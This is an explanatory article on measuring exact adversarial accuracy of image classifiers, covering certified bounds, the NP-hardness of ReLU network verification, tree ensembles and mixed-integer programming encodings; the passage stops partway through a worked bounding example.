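# Exact Adversarial Accuracy of Trained Classifiers, and How It Compares with Certified Lower Bounds

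## What adversarial accuracy is and when a figure for it is exact

Adversarial accuracy measures how well a classifier withstands deliberate tampering with its inputs. A classifier is a function, nowadays usually a neural network, that assigns an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. Its ordinary accuracy is the share of a test set (labelled inputs kept out of training) that it classifies correctly. Its adversarial accuracy, which many papers call robust accuracy, is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size.

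A change too small for a person to notice can often make a trained network misclassify an image. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Researchers have proposed many defences, but scoring them by attacks alone has been unreliable. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that defences which looked successful at publication often failed later against a new class of attack.

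An image has too many permitted variants to run the network on every one. Much of the work uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 × 28 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, a single digit has more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ permitted variants, even when pixels are limited to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. Researchers can instead search for a variant that the network misclassifies, which is called an attack, or prove that none exists, which is called verification.

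### When one image counts as robust

Take an image x with true class y, and let s(x′, k) be the score that the network gives to class k on an input x′. The network predicts the class with the highest score. The permitted inputs form a set B(x, ε), where ε is the radius. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any one coordinate, no pixel may move by more than ε. Each pixel must also stay within the valid range, so Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, write the set coordinate by coordinate:

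max(0, xᵢ − ε) ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ min(1, xᵢ + ε) for every pixel i.

With ε = 0.1, a pixel at 0.5 can take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, but a pixel at 0.03 can only take values from 0 to 0.13, because pixel values can't be negative. An image with a pixel at −0.07 is not a valid adversarial example, even if the network misclassifies it.

The margin at x′ is the true class's score minus the highest other score:

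m(x′) = s(x′, y) − max over k ≠ y of s(x′, k).

The image is robust if the smallest margin anywhere in B(x, ε) is still positive. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, pose this as one minimisation for each wrong class: find the permitted input at which the true class leads class k by the least. A digit therefore needs nine minimisations, and if all nine minima are positive, no permitted perturbation changes the prediction. (Some papers subtract in the opposite order, maximise, and look for a negative result. The content is the same.)

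Adversarial accuracy at radius ε is then

A(ε) = (number of test images whose smallest margin over B(x, ε) is positive) / N,

where N is the size of the test set. An image that the network misclassifies before any tampering fails automatically, because x itself belongs to B(x, ε). Not everyone counts this way. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, note that some authors leave out the inputs that were wrong from the start, which shrinks the denominator and raises the figure. Others, Tjeng and colleagues among them, publish adversarial error, which is 100% minus adversarial accuracy, so that a lower bound on the error is an upper bound on the accuracy.

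### Three outcomes and the bracket they give

Evaluating an image can produce a counterexample, which is a permitted x′ that the network misclassifies. It can also produce a proof that no counterexample exists, found by a program called a verifier that analyzes the whole set B(x, ε) at once. If time runs out before either is found, the image stays unresolved.

The annual competition for verification tools scores its entrants along these lines. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers generally do not know the right answer beforehand, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation gets credit only if it has produced a valid counterexample. This seems right because,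 rounding errors aside, anybody can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, whereas trusting a proof means trusting the program that produced it.

Four accuracy figures follow from these outcomes, and they come in a fixed order. Every image with a valid proof is robust, so certified accuracy (the share proved) cannot exceed the exact adversarial accuracy. A robust image has no counterexample to find and survives any attack whatever, so attack accuracy (the share on which a given attack fails) cannot fall below the exact value. Finally, an image that the network gets wrong unperturbed counts as a success for the attacker, which keeps attack accuracy at or below ordinary accuracy. Hence

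certified accuracy ≤ exact adversarial accuracy ≤ attack accuracy ≤ ordinary accuracy.

Now put in counts. Of the N test images, let C have a proof and U be unresolved; the remaining N − C − U have a counterexample. The number of robust images is at least C. It is at most C + U, which it reaches only if every unresolved image happens to be robust. So

C/N ≤ A(ε) ≤ (C + U)/N.

The bracket is U/N wide, and the figure is exact when U = 0.

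Suppose a network is tested on 10,000 images and misclassifies 300 of them without any perturbation. An attack finds adversarial examples for another 900, a verifier proves the network robust on 8,000, and the remaining 800 are unresolved.

| Figure | Images counted | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 10,000 − 300 = 9,700 | 97% |
| Attack accuracy | 9,700 − 900 = 8,800 | 88% |
| Exact adversarial accuracy | between 8,000 and 8,800 | between 80% and 88% |
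| Certified accuracy | 8,000 | 80% |

The midpoint, 84%, is no better an estimate than other values in the range. Both the attack and the verifier failed on the unresolved images, and there is no reason to assume that half of them are robust. The range can be narrowed only by resolving more images. If another night of computing resolves 500 of the 800, with 450 proofs and 50 new counterexamples, the range becomes 84.5% to 87.5%. The upper end is now below the attack accuracy of 88% because the verifier has found adversarial examples that the attack missed.

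In practice, the bracket can be much wider. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives an MNIST example in which attacks show that adversarial accuracy is at most 48%, while one verifier certifies 22%. Running a verifier that needs less compute first, and a more demanding one only on the remaining images, raised the certified share to 36% for the same network. Proofs from different programs can be pooled because each image needs only one valid proof, but 12% of the images still had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

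### Complete and incomplete verifiers

When a verifier fails on a robust image, it is usually because it computes a lower bound on the smallest margin instead of the smallest margin itself. A positive bound proves the image robust, since the smallest margin must then be positive too, but when the bound is negative the smallest margin may have either sign.

A toy example shows this loss. Let the margin be 0.5 + ReLU(t) − t, where t ranges from −1 to 1 and ReLU(t) = max(t, 0) is the nonlinearity in most networks that people have verified. The margin is exactly 0.5 for positive t, because the last two terms cancel, and larger for negative t. It is always positive, so the input is robust. Interval arithmetic tracks the range of each term separately. It gives ReLU(t) a range of 0 to 1 and −t a range of −1 to 1, so its lower bound on the margin is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. The proof fails because the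 method does not account for both terms depending on the same t. If the problem is split into t ≥ 0 and t ≤ 0, ReLU(t) is linear on each half, so the terms can be combined and the proof succeeds on both.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes interval arithmetic carried through a whole network as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation. An incomplete verifier can prove robustness for some inputs but may leave robust inputs unproved however long it runs. In Tjeng and colleagues' geometric description, it replaces the exact set of final-layer outputs that the permitted inputs can produce with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If the larger set includes outputs that belong to a wrong class, the result is inconclusive. A complete verifier works with the exact set, typically by splitting into cases as above, and given enough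 time it returns a proof of robustness or a valid adversarial example for every input.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that, strictly, an algorithm is sound if its "robust" verdicts are always right and complete if its "not robust" verdicts are always right. In practice, "complete verifier" almost always means one that is both sound and complete.

A complete verifier resolves every query only if it has enough time. Tjeng and colleagues limited their solver to 1,200 seconds per image, and they remark that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, resolving only a fraction of its queries. It still has the advantage that a longer limit lets it resolve more of them, whereas an incomplete method with a fixed relaxation has nothing further to compute. A published figure from a complete verifier is therefore exact only if the number of timeouts is zero.

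### What the word "exact" covers

An exact figure for adversarial accuracy applies only to one trained network, one test set, one norm and one radius. If any of these changes, the accuracy has to be measured again.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, show how much the share of images certified as robust can depend on the network and the radius. They trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed. Ordinary accuracy hardly varied, with a mean of 99.47% and a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They ran a leading complete verifier on the same 100 test images for each network, with five minutes per image. At ε = 0.007, the certified share averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The average was 81.6% at ε = 0.006 and 22.3% at ε = 0.008.

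I would not read too much into the exact size of that spread. The figures are certified shares under a time limit, so some of the variation could come from timeouts. Le and Cao also trained their networks without any method for robustness, and networks trained for robustness may well vary less. Still, it is clear enough that a figure for one network does not transfer to another that differs only in its random seed.

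What a proof covers depends on the norm used to measure perturbations. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so a perturbation of ℓ2 norm at most 0.1 changes each pixel by at most 0.1. A proof for ℓ∞ radius 0.1 therefore also covers ℓ2 radius 0.1. It gives no guarantee for the whole ℓ2 ball of any larger radius, or for rotations and shifts of the image, which change many pixel values by large amounts.

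The exact figure is a count over a particular set of test images, but most readers want to know how the network performs on other images. If the test images are independent draws from the population of interest, the standard error of a share p measured on N images is √(p(1 − p)/N). Tjeng and colleagues obtained an exact value of about 95.6% for one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. With N = 10,000, the standard error is √(0.956 × 0.044 / 10,000), or 0.205 percentage points, and a 95% interval is about ±0.4 points. With 100 images, the interval would be about ±4 points.

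Sampling error adds to the uncertainty from the bracket. In the invented case, where the true value for the test set lies between 80% and 88%, allowing for sampling error widens the range for the population to roughly 79.2% to 88.6%. Almost all of that width comes from the 800 unresolved images, and a bigger test set wouldn't reduce that part unless the verifier also resolved a larger share of the images. The formula also assumes that new data resemble the old. Le and Cao split their 100 images into halves and compared how the ten networks ranked on each. On MNIST the correlation never fell below 96.6%, but on photographs of frost on Mars it fell as low as 31.1%. They ask for confidence intervals and larger, unseen test sets, which is a fair request given these results.

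### The distance to the nearest adversarial example

Adversarial accuracy fixes the radius and counts images. One can also fix the image and look for the radius at which it fails. The minimum adversarial distance of x is

d(x) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ over all valid inputs x′ that the network misclassifies.

The distance d(x) is zero for an image that the classifier already misclassifies. Apart from ties at the boundary, A(ε) is the share of test images with d(x) > ε, so the full set of distances determines the adversarial accuracy at every radius.

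Bosman and colleagues argue that accuracy at a single radius leaves out too much information. Two networks might both score 90% at ε = 0.1, even though most images fail at 0.11 in one and remain robust up to 0.2 in the other. Someone also has to choose the radius in advance, often without a good reason for the choice. A few very robust images can raise the average distance even if the fragile ones don't improve. Reporting the whole distribution of distances is the most informative option, but it takes the most computation.

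A verifier that answers yes or no at a given radius can find the distance by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) start with zero as the lower limit on d(x) and the distance of an adversarial example found by an attack as the upper limit. They run the verifier at a radius between the two. A proof raises the lower limit to that radius, and a counterexample reduces the upper limit. They stop when the limits are within 0.001 of each other, which takes eight halvings if the first example is at distance 0.2. They searched separately for each of the nine wrong labels of ten MNIST digits, or 90 searches for each network and norm. On their ordinarily trained network, only 38 of the 90 ℓ∞ searches finished. For the others they kept the smallest distance found before the timeout, which is only an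 upper bound on the true minimum.

Bosman and colleagues speed up the search by running several radii in parallel. A proof of robustness at one radius also covers all smaller radii, and a counterexample also rules out robustness at all larger ones, so the first answer often makes the other runs unnecessary. They searched a grid of 200 radii between 0.001 and 0.399. If the verifier proves an image robust at 0.003 and finds a counterexample at 0.005, they record 0.003, a safe lower bound. Timeouts at intermediate radii widen the gap between the largest proven radius and the smallest one with a counterexample. With two parallel runs on 12 small MNIST networks, this or a similar failure affected 61 of 2,301 searches. On the training images, each search needed about 12 verifier runs on average, each limited to one hour, whereas adversarial accuracy at one radius needs only a single run per image.

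## Theory: why the exact figure is hard to compute

A verifier can take an hour or more on one image, even for a small network. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact answer almost instantly, and the reason it works shows why neural networks are harder.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant: s(x, k) = wₖ·x + bₖ. For the true class y and a wrong class k, let v = w_y − wₖ be the difference between the two weight vectors. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, the lead of y over k changes by Σ vᵢδᵢ. Each pixel appears in only one term of this sum, so the attacker can pick the worst change for each pixel separately. That means lowering pixel i by ε where vᵢ is positive and raising it by ε where vᵢ is negative. Every term then equals −ε|vᵢ|, and

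smallest lead of y over k = (lead at x) − ε‖v‖₁,

where ‖v‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

For an image with three pixels, v = (2, −1, 0.5) and a lead of 0.6, the ℓ1 norm of v is 3.5. The lead falls to 0.25 at ε = 0.1, so class k can't win, but it falls to −0.1 at ε = 0.2, so class k wins. The exact distance at which the lead reaches zero is 0.6/3.5, or about 0.171. A pixel close to 0 or 1 has less room to move, which only makes its term smaller. For an MNIST digit, the sum has 784 terms for each of nine wrong classes, so computing exact adversarial accuracy on all 10,000 test images takes about 70 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) note in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* that closed-form solutions of this kind exist only for the simplest models.

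### What ReLUs change

A hidden unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's values and outputs ReLU(z). If z is positive over the whole ball, the unit outputs z, and if z is negative over the whole ball, it outputs 0, so the unit is linear in both cases. A unit is unstable if the computed bounds on z allow both signs. Whether z is positive then depends on all the pixels together, so the worst change to one pixel depends on the changes to the others, and the pixel-by-pixel argument no longer works.

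Fixing each unstable unit as on or off makes the network linear on the part of the ball where the units are in those states. Finding the smallest margin on that part is a linear program, which means minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But n unstable units allow up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, each with its own linear program. Ten units give up to 1,024 patterns. Fifty give up to about 10¹⁵, which would take about 36 years to solve at a million linear programs per second, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

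Often far fewer than 2ⁿ patterns can occur. If n units in one layer all take the same single number as input, each unit switches at one threshold, so at most n + 1 patterns are possible. The count of 2ⁿ shows that checking every pattern is slow, but a huge number of cases doesn't by itself make a problem hard. Computers sort long lists quickly, even though a list of n numbers has n! possible orders.

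The exact figure is not necessarily easier to compute for networks without ReLUs. Polynomial networks, which multiply linear functions of the input, have no on/off patterns to list, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead repeatedly halve the range of an input coordinate.

### From a logical formula to a network

The evidence that no fast method exists comes from complexity theory. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time, given a suitable proof. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe that none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

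In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They asked whether any input to a given network satisfies a set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. For robustness, the input constraints describe the perturbation ball and the output constraint requires a wrong class to score at least as high as the true class, so an input that satisfies them all is a counterexample.

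Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three variables or negated variables joined by "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. An example with two clauses is

(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C).

Setting A to true and B and C to false satisfies both clauses, but changing B to true violates the second. Katz and colleagues turn any such formula into a network as follows.

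1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. A negated variable becomes 1 minus that input.
3. A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This equals 0 if all three entries are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The ReLU keeps a clause with two or three true entries from counting more than once.
4. The output adds up the clause values, and the property requires the output to equal the number of clauses.

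The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when some input of zeros and ones meets the property. The network needs only one ReLU per clause, so writing it down takes little time. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast.

This argument has a gap, because the network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. If every input is ½, the entries of each clause add up to 3/2 and each clause value is 1, so this input meets the property for every formula, including contradictory ones. Katz and colleagues saw the problem and added a small circuit to force each input close to 0 or 1. For an input a and a small number τ, the circuit computes ReLU(τ − a) + ReLU(a − 1 + τ), and the property requires the result to lie between 0 and τ.

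Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that this circuit does not work because every value of a from 0 to 1 meets the requirement. For example, a = 2τ gives an output of 0. They replaced the circuit with one based on ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½), which equals |a − ½|. On this range, it equals ½ only at 0 and 1, so requiring exactly ½ for each input forces that input to be 0 or 1.

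Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as evidence for a "yes", but did not show that it can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the on/off pattern as evidence instead. Checking a pattern takes one linear program, and a standard result on linear programs limits the number of digits needed. The theorem therefore holds, although both halves of the original proof had errors.

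### A single image that encodes the formula

The property in that construction is not quite a robustness question, but a simpler network from Sälzer and Lange leads to one. They show that the problem is already hard with a single hidden layer. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network computes

F(x) = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − sum of the entries of clause j),

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. It has 2n + m ReLUs. With inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and at such an input every unsatisfied clause subtracts 1. Hence F(x) = n/2 if and only if x is a satisfying assignment.

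F becomes a classifier if F(x) is the score of the wrong class and the true class has the constant score n/2 − ½. The image to be classified is grey, with every pixel equal to ½, and ε = ½, so the ball contains every valid input. At the grey image F is 0, and the classifier is right. At a satisfying assignment F is n/2, so the wrong class scores higher by ½. If no satisfying assignment exists, F never exceeds n/2 − 1 (assuming three different variables in each clause), because moving inputs away from 0 and 1 to shrink a clause's penalty reduces the first sum by at least as much as it reduces the penalty. The true class then scores higher by at least ½ everywhere. The grey image is therefore robust exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

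For the formula with A, B and C, the true class has a score of 1, and three inputs give these values:

| Input (a, b, c) | First sum | Clause penalties | Wrong class's score F | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½, ½), the grey image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0), fails the second clause | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 0), satisfies both clauses | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The last row is both an adversarial example and a solution of the formula. Because the answer for the formula carries over to the network, formulas with known answers can also be used to make test problems for verifiers.

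The construction also shows why a proof of robustness is much harder to check than a counterexample. Robustness corresponds to the statement that no assignment works, and nobody knows a general form of evidence for such statements that is always short. Such a proof may have to account for an enormous number of on/off patterns.

Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even when all weights and biases come from just three values, one negative, one positive and zero. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, however many inputs the network has, because the number of activation patterns is then bounded too. They conclude that the hardness comes mainly from the number of ReLUs.

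### Approximating the distance

Approximating the minimum adversarial distance can also be hard. An approximation method might certify a distance r within which no adversarial example exists, and guarantee that the true minimum distance is at most, say, twice r. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, for distances measured in the ℓ1 norm, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n unless P = NP. That factor is just below the natural logarithm of n, which is about 9.2 for n = 10,000.

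The proof uses the set cover problem, an example of which is choosing the fewest radio masts that together reach all n villages. Each mast becomes an input and each village a hidden node. The original input is all zeros, and changing an input from 0 to 1 means choosing that mast, which adds 1 to the ℓ1 distance. The network's output turns positive only when the chosen masts reach every village. Inputs can again take fractional values, so the network ignores any input that doesn't exceed 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of masts. The smallest adversarial distance is then almost equal to the smallest number of masts. Earlier work had shown that approximating this number to within a factor just below ln n is NP-hard, so approximating the distance that closely is NP-hard too.

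Weng and colleagues describe n as the number of neurons, but in the proof it is the number of villages, and the network has other units as well. The limit is still logarithmic in the number of neurons, but with a smaller constant. A more important restriction is that the proof depends on the ℓ1 norm adding up the changes. The ℓ∞ norm is no larger when every mast is chosen than when only one is, so this construction gives no limit for ℓ∞, the norm that most exact measurements use.

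Weng and colleagues also state a version under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. This version rules out the same guarantee even for algorithms that run in 2 to the power o(nᶜ) time, for some fixed c between 0 and 1.

### Decision stumps and trees

The exact figure can be computed quickly for some nonlinear classifiers other than neural networks, such as boosted decision stumps. A decision stump compares one feature with a threshold and outputs one of two numbers. Boosting trains many stumps in turn and adds up their outputs. With two classes, the sign of the total gives the class. Andriushchenko and Hein compute the exact ℓ∞ adversarial accuracy of such a sum in O(T log T) time per input, where T is the number of stumps.

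Like the linear formula, their method treats each pixel separately. Suppose pixel 1 has the value 0.5 and ε = 0.1, so it can range from 0.4 to 0.6. One stump adds 0.8 to the true class's margin if the pixel is at least 0.45, and −0.4 otherwise. Another adds −0.3 if the pixel is at least 0.55, and 0.5 otherwise. Together they contribute 0.1 below 0.45, 1.3 between the thresholds and 0.5 from 0.55 upwards, so the worst contribution of pixel 1 is 0.1. Minimizing each stump separately would give −0.4 − 0.3 = −0.7, which is impossible because the pixel would have to be both below 0.45 and at least 0.55. For every pixel, the algorithm sorts the thresholds, computes the stumps' total contribution in each interval, and takes the minimum. It then adds up these minima.

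Exact adversarial accuracy is easy to compute for a single decision tree, for a different reason. The tree sends an input through a series of threshold tests to a leaf, which holds a class label. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, use the fact that the inputs reaching a given leaf form a box, with an interval for each feature. The ℓ∞ distance from an input x to a box is the largest change needed in any one feature to move x inside. The smallest such distance over all leaves with a wrong label is the exact minimum adversarial distance, and finding it takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the tree. One pass over the test set therefore gives the exact adversarial accuracy at every radius.

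The problem becomes hard again when trees are combined into an ensemble. Chen and colleagues credit Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph with proving it NP-complete in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015), which computes exact answers with a mixed-integer program. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) treats this program as the strongest attack on tree ensembles because it finds the nearest adversarial example or shows that none exists.

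The exact figure is hard to compute because all the trees receive the same input. An adversary must pick one leaf from each tree so that the leaves' boxes overlap, and K trees with n leaves each allow up to nᴷ combinations. Chen and colleagues give the running time of the exact computation as the smaller of O(nᴷ) and O((2Kn)ᵈ) for d features, which is polynomial when either the number of trees or the number of features is fixed. Neither bound is much help with 200 trees and 784 pixels. For an MNIST model with 200 trees, the mixed-integer program took around 10 minutes per image, or 69 days for 10,000 images run one at a time. Chen and colleagues' faster method took 12.6 seconds per image, but it certified only a lower bound, 78% at ε = 0.2.

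Andriushchenko and Hein also compute a bound instead of the exact figure for boosted trees. They find each tree's worst output separately and add up the results, the same shortcut that lost precision with the two stumps. The bound still certified 87.5% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3 for trees they had trained to do well on it.

### What solvers could handle around 2017

Before Reluplex, dedicated verification tools worked only on very small networks, such as one hidden layer with 10 to 20 units. In Reluplex, Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to networks with 300 ReLUs. Reluplex temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch. It considers a unit's on and off cases separately only after repairing that unit five times.

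Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and six hidden layers. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, two general-purpose logic solvers solved none, two others solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. According to its logs, Gurobi was quick on queries that did not require splitting into cases and timed out on all that did.

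Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness for one input point at radius 0.01, and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at radius 0.1. At four hours each, 10,000 test images would take one machine more than four and a half years. The networks it was checking had only five inputs, compared with 784 for MNIST. Weng and colleagues called Reluplex computationally infeasible even on a small MNIST classifier. Carlini and colleagues used it for their MNIST searches, many of which timed out.

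### Hard in the worst case, but not for every network

NP-completeness means that, if P ≠ NP, every verifier that is always right must be slow on some networks. It doesn't imply that a network trained to read digits is one of them. The hard networks above have weights that encode a logical puzzle, and there is no reason to expect training to produce such weights.

In practice, the exact search can be far smaller than the worst case. Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits to check one property over 41 networks, or about 37,000 per network, whereas listing every on/off pattern of 300 units would take about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split about 10% of the units, the tightened bounds fixed the rest. Approximation can also be easier in practice than in the worst case. On small networks, the fast lower bounds of Weng and colleagues came within a factor of two to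 three of the exact distances, though no theorem guarantees this for other networks.

Network size alone is also a poor guide to difficulty. Reluplex proved a property for 41 of the 45 aircraft networks but timed out on the other four, even though all 45 have the same number of units. The number of units that are unstable around a given image at a given radius matters more. If none are unstable, the network is linear over the ball and the closed form applies. If 12 are unstable, at most 4,096 patterns remain, whether the network has 300 units or 30,000. A smaller radius leaves fewer units unstable, and a different training method can too. A mixed-integer program benefits from having fewer unstable units because it needs on/off variables only for those units.

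## How a mixed-integer program settles one image

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, usually with a linear objective to minimise. Operations researchers spent decades improving general-purpose MILP solvers before anyone applied one to a neural network. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that better algorithms and faster hardware have together made the best solvers a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

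Tjeng and colleagues wrote the robustness question for one image as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and ran it through Gurobi, the same commercial solver that had timed out on every aircraft query that needed splitting into cases. Their networks were different, but much of the improvement came from how they prepared the program before the search began.

### Robustness as a system with no solution

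The program describes a counterexample. It has a variable for each pixel of the perturbed image x′ and further variables for the values inside the network. Its constraints require three things:

1. x′ lies in B(x, ε), which puts a lower and an upper limit on each pixel.
2. The values in every layer follow from those in the layer before.
3. Some wrong class scores higher than the true class.

If the solver finds values that meet all the constraints, the pixel values among them form an adversarial example. If it proves that no such values exist, the image is robust.

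Weighted sums, convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are all linear, as is batch normalisation once training is over, so the program can express them directly as linear equations. Only ReLUs, maximum pooling and the comparison between classes need whole-number variables. The set of permitted images can be an ℓ∞ ball, any other set described by linear inequalities, or a finite union of such sets. Tjeng and colleagues mention blurring an image with a filter as an example.

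Solvers accept "at least" constraints but not "strictly greater than" ones, so the program needs a rule for ties. The constraint described in *Core Operations*, part of the documentation for Tjeng and colleagues' MIPVerify software, requires the target class to lead by at least a margin that the user sets. If that margin is zero, a tie counts as an adversarial example, which is consistent with the rule that an image is robust only if its smallest margin is positive.

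### One binary variable for each unstable ReLU

Let z be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU and y the unit's output, and suppose that l ≤ z ≤ u for every image in the ball. If u ≤ 0, the unit is always off (y = 0), and if l ≥ 0, it is always on (y = z). In either case the unit is called stable and needs no integer variable, because y is a linear function of z.

An unstable unit has l < 0 < u. Tjeng and colleagues describe it with a binary variable a, which can only be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

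y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Suppose a = 0. Then y ≤ u·a becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 gives y = 0. The inequality y ≥ z then becomes z ≤ 0, so the unit is off. The remaining inequality, y ≤ z − l, has no effect because z is never below l.

Suppose instead that a = 1. Then y ≤ z − l(1 − a) becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. Since y ≥ 0, z must also be at least 0, so the unit is on. The constraint y ≤ u has no effect because z is never above u. At z = 0, both values of a are possible, and both give y = 0.

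*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that every correct pair of z and y satisfies the inequalities for some a, and that every solution of the inequalities gives a correct pair. The inequalities for all the units together therefore describe the whole network exactly, provided that all the bounds l and u are valid.

This is called a big-M formulation, after the large constant M that traditionally appears in place of u and −l. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026), a tutorial, warns that constants that are too large cause numerical trouble, while ones that are too small make the model wrong. Many solvers therefore also accept "if a = 0, then y = 0" as a constraint and set the constants automatically.

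### The highest wrong score

Instead of solving a separate program for each of the nine wrong classes, Tjeng and colleagues use a single one, with a variable t for the highest wrong score. Let sₖ be the score of wrong class k, with bounds lₖ and uₖ. Each class gets a binary variable aₖ, exactly one of these variables equals 1, and for every k

t ≥ sₖ and t ≤ sₖ + (1 − aₖ)(Uₖ − lₖ),

where Uₖ is the largest upper bound among the other wrong classes. If aₖ = 1, the two inequalities force t = sₖ, and class k has the highest wrong score. If aₖ = 0, the upper limit on t is at least Uₖ. It has no effect, because the class that does have the highest score is one of the others.

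The program leaves out many classes before the search. Suppose the scores of three wrong classes lie in the ranges 2 to 5, 1 to 4 and −3 to 1. The program leaves out the third class, which can never have the highest score because the first always scores at least 2. It also leaves out any wrong class whose upper bound is below the true class's lower bound. If this second test removes every wrong class, the image is robust and no search is needed.

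### Interval and triangle bounds on a small network

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that can each range from −1 to 1. The original input is (0, 0) and ε = 1, so the ball is the whole square. The first layer computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the true class's margin is

m = c − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), with c = 2.5.

This network is small enough to solve by hand, one on/off pattern at a time:

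| Units that are on | Margin | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| only the z₁ unit | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| only the z₂ unit | 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 |
| both | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |

The exact minimum is +0.5, which the margin reaches at every point of the edge x₁ = 1. The input is robust.

Interval arithmetic cannot certify this image. Both z₁ and z₂ range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU ranges from 0 to 2, and the lower bound on the margin is 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. The margin cannot actually be that low, because z₁ and z₂ would both have to equal 2, and z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 while z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

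A linear program gives a better bound. It keeps all the inequalities of the MILP but lets each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which is called the linear relaxation. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) work out in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* what this does to a single unit. The output y can be as large as the smaller of u·a and z − l(1 − a). The first of these expressions grows with a and the other shrinks, so the best choice of a makes them equal, at a = (z − l)/(u − l). The result is

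y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This line and the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z enclose a triangle on a graph of y against z, with corners at z = l, z = 0 and z = u. The true ReLU runs along the triangle's two lower sides. The relaxation's largest overestimate of the output is −lu/(u − l), at z = 0.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper side of the triangle is y ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the limits for the two units gives

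y₁ + y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3,

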